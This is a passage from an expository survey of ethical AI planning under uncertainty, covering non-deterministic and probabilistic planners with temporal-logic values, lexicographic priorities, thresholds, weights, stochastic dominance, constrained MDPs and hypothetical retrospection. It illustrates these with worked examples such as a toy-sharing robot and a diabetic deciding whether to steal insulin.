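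According to *The Planning Spectrum* (2011), a strong policy may not exist if objects keep slipping from a robot's hand, whereas strong cyclic policies allow trial and error. Rob's policy of offering a toy until the child has it is strong cyclic if the number of steps is unlimited. It is not strong, because the toy could slip every time.

Fairness is a natural assumption when chance determines the outcome. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) explains that whether a policy achieves a goal with probability one depends on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Rob therefore has the same guarantee of eventually succeeding whether the toy slips 1% or 99% of the time, although at 99% he needs 100 attempts on average. He no longer has that guarantee if he is limited to four steps.

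The assumption is unsafe when something other than chance determines the outcome. If Beth grabs at the toy each time Rob offers it to Adam, Rob may never succeed by repeating the offer. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) associates strong policies with an adversarial environment, which may always produce the effects that hurt the agent.

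Repeating an action also helps satisfy some values but not others. A policy can still satisfy "Adam eventually has a toy" after any number of failed attempts. But a single injury permanently violates "Nobody is ever injured", so even in a fair environment, a policy can guarantee this value only by avoiding every action that might injure someone.

To rank policies with a value base, a planner might list the values that each policy guarantees and compare the lists level by level. This method can pick the worse policy. Suppose Rob has a single toy and can either keep it or roll it across the floor, where one of two children will pick it up, but he can't tell which. Neither policy guarantees either child's subsistence, and the two also tie on property, so equality is the tiebreaker. Rob keeps the toy because that guarantees equality, as neither child has a toy. Yet both possible histories of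 rolling the toy are better than the history of keeping it, since one child gets a toy.

Comparing worst histories avoids this mistake. The worst history of rolling the toy satisfies one subsistence value and the only history of keeping it satisfies none, so Rob rolls it. A planner can find the best worst case by checking, for each rank in the quantitative ordering, whether some policy guarantees a history of at least that rank. Each check involves a single LTLf formula, because "at least one child has a toy at the end" can be written as one formula without specifying which child.

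### Finding policies for temporal values

Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals*, showed how to answer such questions with existing planning software. A FOND planner handles only goals about the final state, so the researchers translate the LTLf formula into an *automaton*. This is a device with a finite number of internal states that reads a history one moment at a time and ends in an accepting state if the formula holds. The researchers then add the automaton's states to the description of the world and make reaching an accepting state the goal.

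For the property value, the planner only has to track whether anyone has taken a toy so far. It does this with an extra proposition that becomes true when someone first takes a toy and stays true, and the goal is for this proposition to be false at the end. The method then converts the resulting policy back into a controller for the original problem. Every run of this controller must either end with the formula satisfied or go on forever in a way that violates fairness.

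The choice of automaton affects the size of the translated problem and which policies the planner can find. *Alternating* automata grow only linearly with the formula. An earlier linear translation by Torres and Baier handled all finite-trace formulas when actions were deterministic. With non-deterministic actions, Camacho and colleagues' linear translation is incomplete, so it can miss a policy that exists. Their other translation uses non-deterministic automata and is complete. It can grow exponentially with the formula, but they report that it did not in practice and that it outperformed the linear one.

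Later work dropped the fairness assumption. Camacho and McIlraith's *Strong Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning with LTL and LTLf Goals* (2019) looks for policies that succeed in every possible history, and *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) encodes temporal goals for the same purpose.

Non-determinism makes planning harder in the worst case, and how much harder depends partly on how the values are written. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) considers formulas that look back from the end of a history, such as "nobody has ever taken a toy". Planning for these goals is PSPACE-complete with deterministic actions. With non-deterministic actions, it is EXPTIME-complete for both strong and strong cyclic policies, where EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. For LTLf formulas, which look forward, constructing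 a strong policy can take doubly exponential time. Formulas that look back are easier to plan for because a planner can update the truth of each part from its truth one step earlier, without keeping track of many possible futures.

### Strict priority with known probabilities

When the probabilities are known, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), and each policy has a probability distribution over histories. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) points out that methods for deterministic planning do not carry over, because a planner has to compare these distributions.

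The obvious way to extend the quantitative ordering is to replace the number of values satisfied at each level with the expected number. If a level contains one value, this is the probability of satisfying it. Suppose a hospital robot has the value "nobody is injured" at level 1 and "the medicine arrives" at level 2, and can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Probability of no injury | Probability of delivery |
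|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9990 | 1 |
| B | 0.9991 | 0 |

Plan B ranks higher when the plans are compared level by level, because its risk of injury is lower by 1 in 10,000. If the robot faced this choice 10,000 times and chose B each time, it would prevent one injury on average and fail to deliver 10,000 packets of medicine.

In the deterministic model, the second level mattered because plans often tied at the first. A level with one value has only two possible scores, 0 and 1. A probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so two policies that use different corridors or move at different speeds will almost never have exactly the same chance of an injury. The first level then decides nearly every choice, and the rest of the value base has almost no effect.

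The difference that decides the ranking may also be too small to measure. For a gap of 0.0001 between these two plans to equal two standard errors, someone would have to run each plan about 760,000 times. With fewer runs, the estimates could easily put the plans in the wrong order.

A planner without the probabilities would have made the better choice here. It could determine only that both plans might injure someone, so it would treat them as equal at level 1 and choose A because A does better on delivery. But it would also choose a plan that delivered the medicine and injured someone half the time, so ignoring the probabilities doesn't solve the problem.

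### Thresholds and tolerances

One remedy is to set a *threshold* for the first level and treat every plan that meets it as safe enough. With a threshold of 0.999, A and B both pass, and A ranks higher because it delivers the medicine.

Small risks add up, so a series of runs can fail the standard even though each run meets it. If the robot carries out plan A 100 times and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After 693 runs, at least one injury is more likely than not.

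The planner could apply the threshold to the whole series, but then each of 100 runs would have to avoid injury with a probability of about 0.99999, and neither plan is that safe. If the planner picks the safest plan when none meets the threshold, it returns to B. Its choice therefore depends on whether the programmer treats a delivery, a day's work or the robot's whole service life as one plan.

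Using a threshold also means that differences in safety above it don't affect the ranking. A plan with a 0.9990 chance of no injury would rank above a plan with a 0.99999 chance if the first plan satisfied one more minor value.

Another remedy is to set a *tolerance* and treat two plans as tied at level 1 when the difference between them is small. This preserves the comparison of risks but can produce circular preferences. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and there are three plans:

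| Plan | Probability at level 1 | Score at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.900 | 3 |
| Q | 0.908 | 2 |
| R | 0.916 | 1 |

P and Q differ by 0.008 at level 1, so they tie there and P wins on level 2. Q beats R for the same reason. But P and R differ by 0.016, more than the tolerance, so R beats P. Every plan loses to another, so there is no non-dominated plan. A planner that compared two plans and then the winner with the third would choose R if it started with P and Q, P if it started with Q and R, and Q if it started with P and R.

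A planner can avoid the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the highest probability among the available plans. R has the highest probability, Q is within 0.01 of it and P is not, so the planner drops P and chooses Q. But if R becomes unavailable, Q has the highest probability and P is within 0.01 of it, so the planner switches to P, even though it was not going to choose R.

### Weights

Weights avoid both problems. If avoiding an injury counts for W and delivering the medicine counts for 1, plan A has an expected total of 0.9990W + 1 and plan B has 0.9991W. Choosing B over A means giving up an average of 10,000 deliveries for each injury prevented, so A is better when W is below 10,000. Every plan gets a number, so there are no cycles. For any W below 10,000, the planner chooses A whether it considers one run or 100, because each run adds the same expected difference.

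*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) extends LTLf to express prioritised goals and computes a policy that minimises an expected dissatisfaction score. Because the score is an average, a large enough improvement elsewhere can outweigh a slightly greater chance of missing an important goal.

How far weights preserve strict priority depends on the value base. Suppose W is 5,000 and there is only one delivery to make. Strict priority then holds when outcomes are certain, as it does with the weights for Rob's toys. It fails only in choices between risky plans, where the robot accepts an extra 0.0001 chance of injury to deliver the medicine. But if the value base counted every delivery, 5,001 deliveries would outweigh a certain injury, a trade-off that lexicographic levels rule out.

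Machine ethics approaches that account for chance usually average over the possible outcomes. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most existing approaches either assume deterministic actions or maximise expected utility.

### Stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance* compares risky plans without weights, using only the order of the outcomes. One plan dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. For the hospital robot, the best outcome is a delivery without an injury, followed by no injury and no delivery, then an injury with a delivery, and finally an injury without one:

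| Result | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| No injury and a delivery | 0.9990 | 0 |
| No injury | 0.9990 | 0.9991 |
| Anything better than an injury without a delivery | 1 | 0.9991 |

A is ahead in the first and third rows and B is ahead in the second, so neither dominates. Comparing the plans level by level forces the robot to choose B, whereas stochastic dominance doesn't rank either plan above the other. A would dominate B if the two were equally safe.

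Rahmani and colleagues apply stochastic dominance to preferences over temporal goals, including preferences that leave some outcomes unranked. In their main example, a gardener has a robot bee that pollinates flowers. Its battery lasts 12 steps, it must hide from a bird, and it cannot pollinate in the rain. The gardener most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then something else. He doesn't rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with tulips.

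When some outcomes are incomparable, "at least that good" can be extended in several natural ways. Rahmani and colleagues study three, called the strong, weak and weak* orders. Under the weak order, plans are compared, for each outcome, by the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. Under the weak* order, they are compared by the probability of avoiding that outcome and everything worse. Under the strong order, they are compared by the probability of getting an outcome in each group that includes everything better than any of its members.

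They illustrate the difference with four abstract outcomes, one best, one worst and two incomparable ones in between. The qualitative ordering of Rob's toys has the same structure at the subsistence level, since giving a toy only to Adam and giving one only to Beth are incomparable. Applied to the toys, their numbers describe two policies. Policy 1 gives a toy only to Adam with probability 0.5, only to Beth with probability 0.3, and to neither with probability 0.2. Policy 2 gives toys to both with probability 0.3, only to Adam with probability 0.2, and to neither with probability 0.5.

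| Result | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Orders that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a toy | 0 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| Adam has a toy | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| Beth has a toy | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| At least one has a toy | 0.8 | 0.5 | strong, weak* |

The weak order ranks policy 2 higher because it has a better chance of satisfying both children. The weak* order ranks policy 1 higher because it is less likely to leave both with nothing. The strong order uses all four results and ranks neither policy above the other. If all outcomes are comparable, the three orders agree, so a programmer who uses the quantitative ordering doesn't need to choose among them.

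To compute a policy, Rahmani and colleagues combine the MDP with an automaton that tracks which goals a history has satisfied. For each result that the chosen order tests, they set a separate objective of making that result as likely as possible. They prove that a policy is non-dominated if it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without making another worse. Finding all such policies is generally infeasible, and a robot can follow only one of them. In their case study, they use weights to select policies and examine how different weights change the probability of each goal.

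### The philosophical case against absolute priorities

Philosophers have found the same difficulties in moral theories that treat some considerations as infinitely more important than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that debates about cases with known outcomes often suggest principles that are hard to extend to cases with uncertain outcomes. For example, a theory may forbid killing an innocent person even to save several others, but not settle what to do about a tiny risk of killing one.

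Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolute prohibitions cannot accommodate risk. In their best-known example, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier endangering it. The absolutist theory in the example permits killing someone who is deliberately endangering others but absolutely forbids killing someone who is doing so innocently. The person with the rifle can't be sure whether either skier is acting deliberately.

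Suppose that shooting is permissible when the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is then permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory with lexical priority, including theories about which goods to promote. He considers three ways for such a theory to treat a probability p of violating the higher consideration:

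- If any p above 0 is decisive, almost everything is forbidden. Any action might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making.
- If only p = 1 is decisive, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- If p is decisive above some threshold, two actions can each be right, whether or not the agent performs the other, and still be wrong together.

Comparing expected scores level by level has the first of these problems, because any difference in risk outweighs every value at a lower level. The case of the 100 deliveries has the third problem.

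Huemer also shows how a threshold can fail when the higher value is something to promote. A donor with $20,000 can either give $10,000 each to two struggling artists or help the poor. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, so neither gift is justified alone. Together, the two gifts raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so under the threshold the donor should support both artists.

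A defender could apply the threshold to a whole series of actions. Huemer replies that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would almost certainly include some wrongful convictions. If each juror instead counted only the risks from their own past verdicts, the proof needed to convict would depend on who was on the jury.

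Another defence applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. If the robot's 100 deliveries endanger 100 different patients, each faces a risk of only 0.1%. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the theory forbids the shooting and allows the destruction of a city. Huemer also rejects an appeal to the doctrine of double effect, because someone who harms a person intentionally may still be unsure whether that person is innocent.

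His own solution is to give up infinite priority. A certain violation of a consideration has a finite weight W, and a violation with probability p has weight p × W. Justice and individual rights can still be very important, but a large enough benefit can outweigh them.

### Defences and repairs

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney lists them among the defenders of the threshold view and reports their complaint that hardly any secular contemporary deontologist is an absolutist. A deontologist who thinks rights can be outweighed in extreme cases can adopt finite weights. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

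Lazar (2019) argues that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their values. They can do this without giving anything infinite weight, as long as the total value of the lesser good has a ceiling. Suppose an injury counts for −1, the first delivery for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. No number of deliveries adds up to 1, so deliveries can never justify an injury that is sure to happen, but one delivery can justify a small risk of injury.

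A drawback of the ceiling is that the robot eventually stops delivering. With these numbers, it would choose plan A over plan B for its first 13 deliveries but not for the 14th, which is worth only about 0.00006, less than the extra 0.0001 risk. If the value of each delivery declined more slowly, the robot would stop later, but any ceiling eventually makes further deliveries worth less than a given risk.

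*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a different strategy, which is to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. A robot that ignored every risk up to 0.001 would treat both plans as perfectly safe and choose A. It would also choose A on each of 100 occasions, so the 9.5% chance of an injury remains.

Tarsney tries to explain where a threshold could come from. In his example, someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 and helping is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any outcome without a promise, and breaking one is worse. Let p be the probability that the person made the promise. The probability of an outcome at least as good as attending the game without breaking a promise is p if the person helps and 1 − p if they go to the game. Helping is at least as likely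 as going to the game to reach every other level of value, so it stochastically dominates going to the game exactly when p is at least 0.5.

The threshold changes with the circumstances. If the person's team has a one-in-three chance of losing and spoiling the afternoon, the probability of a good afternoon with no broken promise falls to (2/3)(1 − p), and helping dominates whenever p is at least 0.4.

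This threshold does not apply to the planners in the Toulouse model. It assumes that keeping a promise is better than never having made one, but a formula such as "no promise is broken" is equally true in both cases. If the two count the same, then unless it is certain that the promise was made, choosing the game has some chance of the best outcome and helping has none, so helping does not dominate. Tarsney notes that weaker assumptions are enough when people are also uncertain about how much else is at stake, and that the threshold can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

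Tarsney concedes that a threshold of 0.5 seems far too lenient for serious prohibitions. A judge should not disregard the ban on punishing innocent people just because the defendant is slightly more likely to be guilty than not. But Tarsney presents the threshold as a minimum, and a deontologist can add stricter requirements on other grounds.

Tarsney proposes to solve the problem of the two skiers by judging each choice separately. If it is right to shoot each skier, it is right to shoot both, whatever the combined risk. Jackson and Smith had asked about someone who could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney replies that this still involves two choices, as long as the person could also have shot either skier alone. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and the combined risk makes shooting impermissible. Whether someone may kill both skiers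 with one bullet therefore depends on whether they could have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

He has no complete account of what counts as a separate choice and allows that this may be fatal to his proposal. He suggests counting the things that the agent can control independently. If the hospital robot can make or skip each delivery separately, 100 deliveries would be 100 choices by this count, and plan A would be acceptable every time. But a planner chooses a whole policy at the start because the effects of one action often depend on the others. If it had to judge each delivery separately, it could not consider the 9.5% risk, even when a slower route for the whole day would nearly eliminate it.

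## Ethical planners that use probabilities

A planner given the probability of each outcome can evaluate a whole policy before acting, but it still needs a rule for using those probabilities to choose a policy. Some planners maximise a single score, some maximise an ordinary reward, such as speed, within moral limits, and others compare policies by the objections that could arise after each outcome. These approaches can lead to different choices even when only two actions are available.

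Kolker and colleagues use a case that Jules Coleman discussed in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. Each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

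### Working backwards from the horizon

An MDP for this problem consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step, and a horizon of H steps. The best total that an agent can expect from state s at time t is given by the *Bellman equation*:

V\*(s, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′, t + 1)]

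The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V\* is 0 at the horizon. Each value depends only on values one step later, so a planner starts with the last step and works back to the first.

Suppose each death has a reward of −10 and everything else has a reward of 0. If Hal is still alive without insulin when the second hour begins, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6. Stealing is worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5, so he should steal. When the first hour begins, stealing is again worth −5. Waiting for an hour and then making the best choice is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. Hal should therefore steal at once. There is no need to evaluate waiting in both hours, which is worth −6 + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4.

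| Policy | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.70 | 0.10 | −8 |
| Wait throughout | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 |

Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong answer. If the risk of waiting were 0.4 an hour, waiting one hour would be worth −4, which is better than stealing. A planner that compared the actions one hour at a time would make Hal wait twice, for a total of −4 + 0.6 × (−4) = −6.4. Working backwards shows that he should steal if he has two hours left and wait if he has only one. Because the best action can depend on the time left as well as on the state, Kolker and colleagues use policies that take both into account.

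Working backwards also means the planner doesn't have to evaluate every policy separately. A larger version of Hal's problem has 286 combinations of state and time. Even with only two actions available in each, there would be 2²⁸⁶ policies, but the planner needs just one pass through the 286 combinations.

### Putting every harm on one scale

Maximising expected utility gives Hal a clear answer only because someone has already decided what each outcome is worth. Scoring outcomes at −10 per death assumes that Hal's and Carla's lives are equally important and that the theft itself is harmless. Waiting would be better if Carla's death counted more than 2.36 times as much as Hal's, perhaps because Hal would be responsible for it, or if the theft carried a penalty above 3.4, about a third of the penalty for a death.

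Kolker and colleagues object that there is no agreed method for choosing utilities. In their example, an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, so ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuition. Changing the utility of a death to −1,000 would leave the same problem, with a hundred injuries as bad as a death.

A designer can also use the numbers to shape behaviour, without claiming that they measure how bad anything is. In reinforcement learning, the designer can add ethical rewards and penalties to the ordinary ones. Kolker and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors (2020) that adjusts penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy actions so that agents learn ethically aligned policies. A later paper, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, approaches the design with learning that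 handles several objectives.

Hal would wait if the penalty for theft were 3.5, but would steal if it were 3.3. If stealing were certain to save both lives, the penalty would have to exceed 8.4 to stop him. A designer who wants to prevent theft therefore has to set the penalty for a particular environment and decide beforehand that preventing theft is right. This kind of reward design helps an agent learn to follow a norm, but it does not settle whether Hal's situation justifies an exception.

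The agent in Stojanovski et al. (2024) avoids harm first and maximises good second, rather than trading one against the other at a single exchange rate. It therefore faces the problem with strict priorities under risk. According to Kolker et al., the agent's rewards depend on the values that each action promotes or demotes, and an action can also repair earlier damage.

### Reward within a moral constraint

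Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task separate from the ethics. They argue against combining the two in one reward function because small changes to the function can cause large changes in behaviour, and because the combination requires converting between things that may have no common measure.

Their system has three parts. A decision-making model, such as an MDP, describes the task. An *ethical context* contains the information needed to judge behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states. A *moral principle* ρ classifies each policy π as moral or immoral. The system then solves this problem:

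maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

Here V^π is the value of the policy for the task. Svegliato and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its variables are *occupancy measures*, one for each pair of state and action. Each is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these variables. Some constraints ensure that the agent cannot leave a state more often than it enters or starts in it, and a further constraint represents the moral principle.

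Svegliato and colleagues implement simplified versions of three ethical theories. The table applies them to Hal, assuming that the planner's ordinary task is to keep him alive:

| Theory | Condition on the policy | A version for Hal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It has no chance of entering a forbidden state | Carla's death is forbidden | Wait throughout |
| Prima facie duties | The expected penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance | Carla's death has a penalty of 1 and the tolerance is 0.25 | Steal at once |
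| Virtue ethics | It uses only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state | All the exemplars waited | Wait throughout |

The conditions in these frameworks are simpler than the ethical theories they are named after, and Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks may not capture every nuance of those theories. Their version of divine command theory, for example, is a ban on certain states and works the same way whoever issues it.

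The moral principle also doesn't quite match the linear program. As written, the principle requires that no state lead to a forbidden one, even if the agent never reaches the first state. A state in which Carla is dead leads to itself, because she stays dead, so the principle would rule out every policy. The linear program gives the intended result because the occupancy measure of an unreachable state is 0.

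Tolerances can make it best for a planner to act at random. Suppose Hal's planner may accept a chance of at most 0.1 that Carla dies. Stealing at once exceeds this limit, but waiting an hour and then stealing meets it exactly and gives Hal a 30% chance of survival. The linear program can do better by choosing at random whether Hal breaks into Carla's house. If he steals at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits throughout, Carla's risk is still 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and Hal survives with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 39.6%. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

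Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use *constrained MDPs*, which limit an expected cost, to keep agents from causing damage. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral alignment in agents that make sequences of decisions, defines a constrained MDP as an MDP with several cost functions, each with its own upper bound. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the same techniques to moral obligations. There, an agent respects a moral constraint if a violation remains sufficiently unlikely throughout its sequence of actions, and a filter removes actions likely to lead to one.

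*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also has the agent maximise a single reward, but writes the constraint as a formula in a logic of obligation. It says that probability thresholds in engineering often come from studies of how often components fail and from a broader case for what level of safety is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to set a limit on brake failures, but component failure rates cannot determine how much risk Hal may impose on Carla.

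### What compliance costs

Svegliato and colleagues measure the *price of morality*, which is the largest difference across all states between the value of the best unconstrained policy and the value of the best moral policy. For Hal, forbidding any risk to Carla lowers his chance of survival from 0.75 to 0.16, so the price is 0.59.

Their experiments use a simulated self-driving car that has to cross a city quickly. On each road it sees light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses to drive at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. Without ethics, the car takes the shortest route at high speed. The table gives the price of each framework on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy:

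| Framework | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
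| Virtue: exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the cautious version of virtue ethics lengthen each journey by the same percentage. Both make the car drive at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, so in this city it makes no difference which of the two theories the car follows. The choice of settings matters much more. When exemplars who avoid highways and crowded places are added, the second journey takes 94% longer than it would without ethical constraints, up from 22%.

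With a tolerance of 9, the car speeds on its first road with some probability if traffic is light, then drives properly for the rest of the journey. It uses up its permitted violations where they save time, much as Hal's planner used its permitted risk to Carla.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car to follow a moral requirement. The car could drive too fast for the traffic at most once in expectation, and could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this once by changing the reward function and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance. Every policy made with the duties was optimal and met the requirement, while most of those made with the reward function were either too slow or broke the requirement too often. Defining the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward function.

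The study supports the claim that people find it hard to produce a specific behaviour by adjusting rewards. However, it had only seven participants, and the task suited the duties framework particularly well because it required a limit on the expected number of violations, which is exactly what that framework expresses.

### When no policy complies

A constraint can rule out every policy. If the forbidden states include Hal's death as well as Carla's, waiting and stealing are both ruled out, since each carries some risk of a death. Under virtue ethics, no action is permitted if no exemplar was ever in Hal's position. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable*. They advise its developer to reconsider the moral implications and, if it is safe, change the model of the task or the ethical context.

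That advice is sensible before a robot goes into service, but it doesn't help Hal, who must act within the hour. The moral principle classifies policies only as moral or immoral, so it cannot identify the least bad of several immoral ones. Grandi and colleagues ranked plans partly to avoid this problem.

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the method to act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance. These theories require a model of the *moral community*, which is everyone whose interests count. In some cases, the computation needed to build the constraints grows exponentially with the number of members.

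To apply the veil of ignorance, the developer first chooses which facts about an agent's situation to ignore. The value of the agent's policy must then be within a set tolerance of the value for every other member whose situation is otherwise the same. A policy therefore fails if it leaves the agent much better or much worse off than those members. Nashed and colleagues find that the same scenario can have a solution under one framework but not under another.

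### Judging a choice from its outcomes

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection* for making ethical decisions when outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker imagines looking back from the end of each important possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given the information available at the time. Hansson wants people to look especially for outcomes that are both probable and hard to defend.

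*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, who developed it. A person can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss gets nothing but can still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple. Someone who takes the apple can't defend passing up that chance in the same way. The coin is therefore the better choice, and this conclusion doesn't depend on deciding exactly how many apples a holiday is worth.

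Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often feel regret about things they could not have known. He uses *negative retrospection* for finding that a decision was flawed given what the person knew when making it. Losing a good bet does not justify negative retrospection, but it does create regret in the decision-theoretic sense that Parker and colleagues use.

Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into an algorithm in 2023 and extended it from single actions to policies in 2025. For every policy π and every history h it could produce, the algorithm creates an argument that it was right to use π in the initial situation, resulting in h with probability P(h). Arguments for different policies can then *attack* each other. The argument for policy π with history h attacks the argument for policy π′ with history h′, according to some moral theory, if the answer to both of these *critical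 questions* is yes:

1. Did h′ violate the theory when h did not?
2. Was π′ expected to violate the theory more than π was?

For utilitarianism, the first question is whether h has more utility than h′, and the second is whether π has more expected utility than π′. Using the second question avoids blaming people who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky.

Policies that face no attacks are the best. If there are none, Kolker and colleagues choose a policy with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which they describe as the probability of ending in negative retrospection. They sum this over the moral theories, so non-acceptability can exceed 1.

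Someone who approves the system also ranks the theories, and several can share a rank. A theory cannot be used to attack a policy in favour of an alternative if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy over that alternative. Theories with the same rank do not block each other's attacks. Some other planners instead give the theories votes.

### Hal's choice under different rankings

Suppose Hal's planner uses utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing, under which any chance of theft counts as a violation. Stealing at once has the highest expected utility, so utilitarianism never attacks it. The rule attacks every history of that plan, which gives the plan a non-acceptability of 1. If Hal waits, he obeys the rule, but utilitarianism attacks both histories in which he dies, because both neighbours might have lived if he had stolen the insulin. Those histories have a total probability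 of 0.84.

At equal rank, then, Hal should wait. Kolker and colleagues give these two figures, and the same definitions produce the rest of the table:

| Ranking | Wait throughout | Wait an hour, then steal | Steal at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism only | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 | Steal at once |
| Utilitarianism first, the rule second | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 | Steal at once |
| Equal rank | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1 | Wait throughout |
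| The rule first, utilitarianism second | 0 | 1.16 | 1 | Wait throughout |

The paper's worked example counts each theory at most once per history, but its general formula counts every attacking argument, so the two are not equivalent. In a choice between waiting throughout and stealing at once, the formula gives stealing a score of 3, because three possible histories of waiting attack each history of stealing. Waiting stays at 0.84. Under this formula, irrelevant details could change the choice. If the model distinguished between four shelves where Hal might find the insulin, there would be four histories in which both survive, and the score for waiting would rise to 3.36. The published algorithm avoids this problem by merging histories that have the same moral worth.

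### Where the choice departs from expected utility

If utilitarianism is the only theory, comparing outcomes in pairs always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility. A policy with the highest expected utility faces no attacks, because no alternative passes the second critical question. Every other policy faces at least one attack from a policy with higher expected utility. To escape all such attacks, its worst history would have to be at least as good as the better policy's best history, and then its expected utility could not be lower.

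Comparing outcomes therefore affects the choice only when there is more than one theory. Even with one theory, the comparison lets the robot explain its choice. If someone says "you should have done the other thing", the robot can reply that the other option had worse prospects.

In the main case in the 2023 paper, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. The library can use other students' borrowing records to identify a useful book. If it recommends the book, the student has a 54% chance of passing, compared with 30% otherwise, but there is a 5% chance that the other students find out that it used their data. If passing counts for 1 and being found out for −1, the algorithm recommends the book. If being found out counts for −5, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.30, and the algorithm does not recommend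 it.

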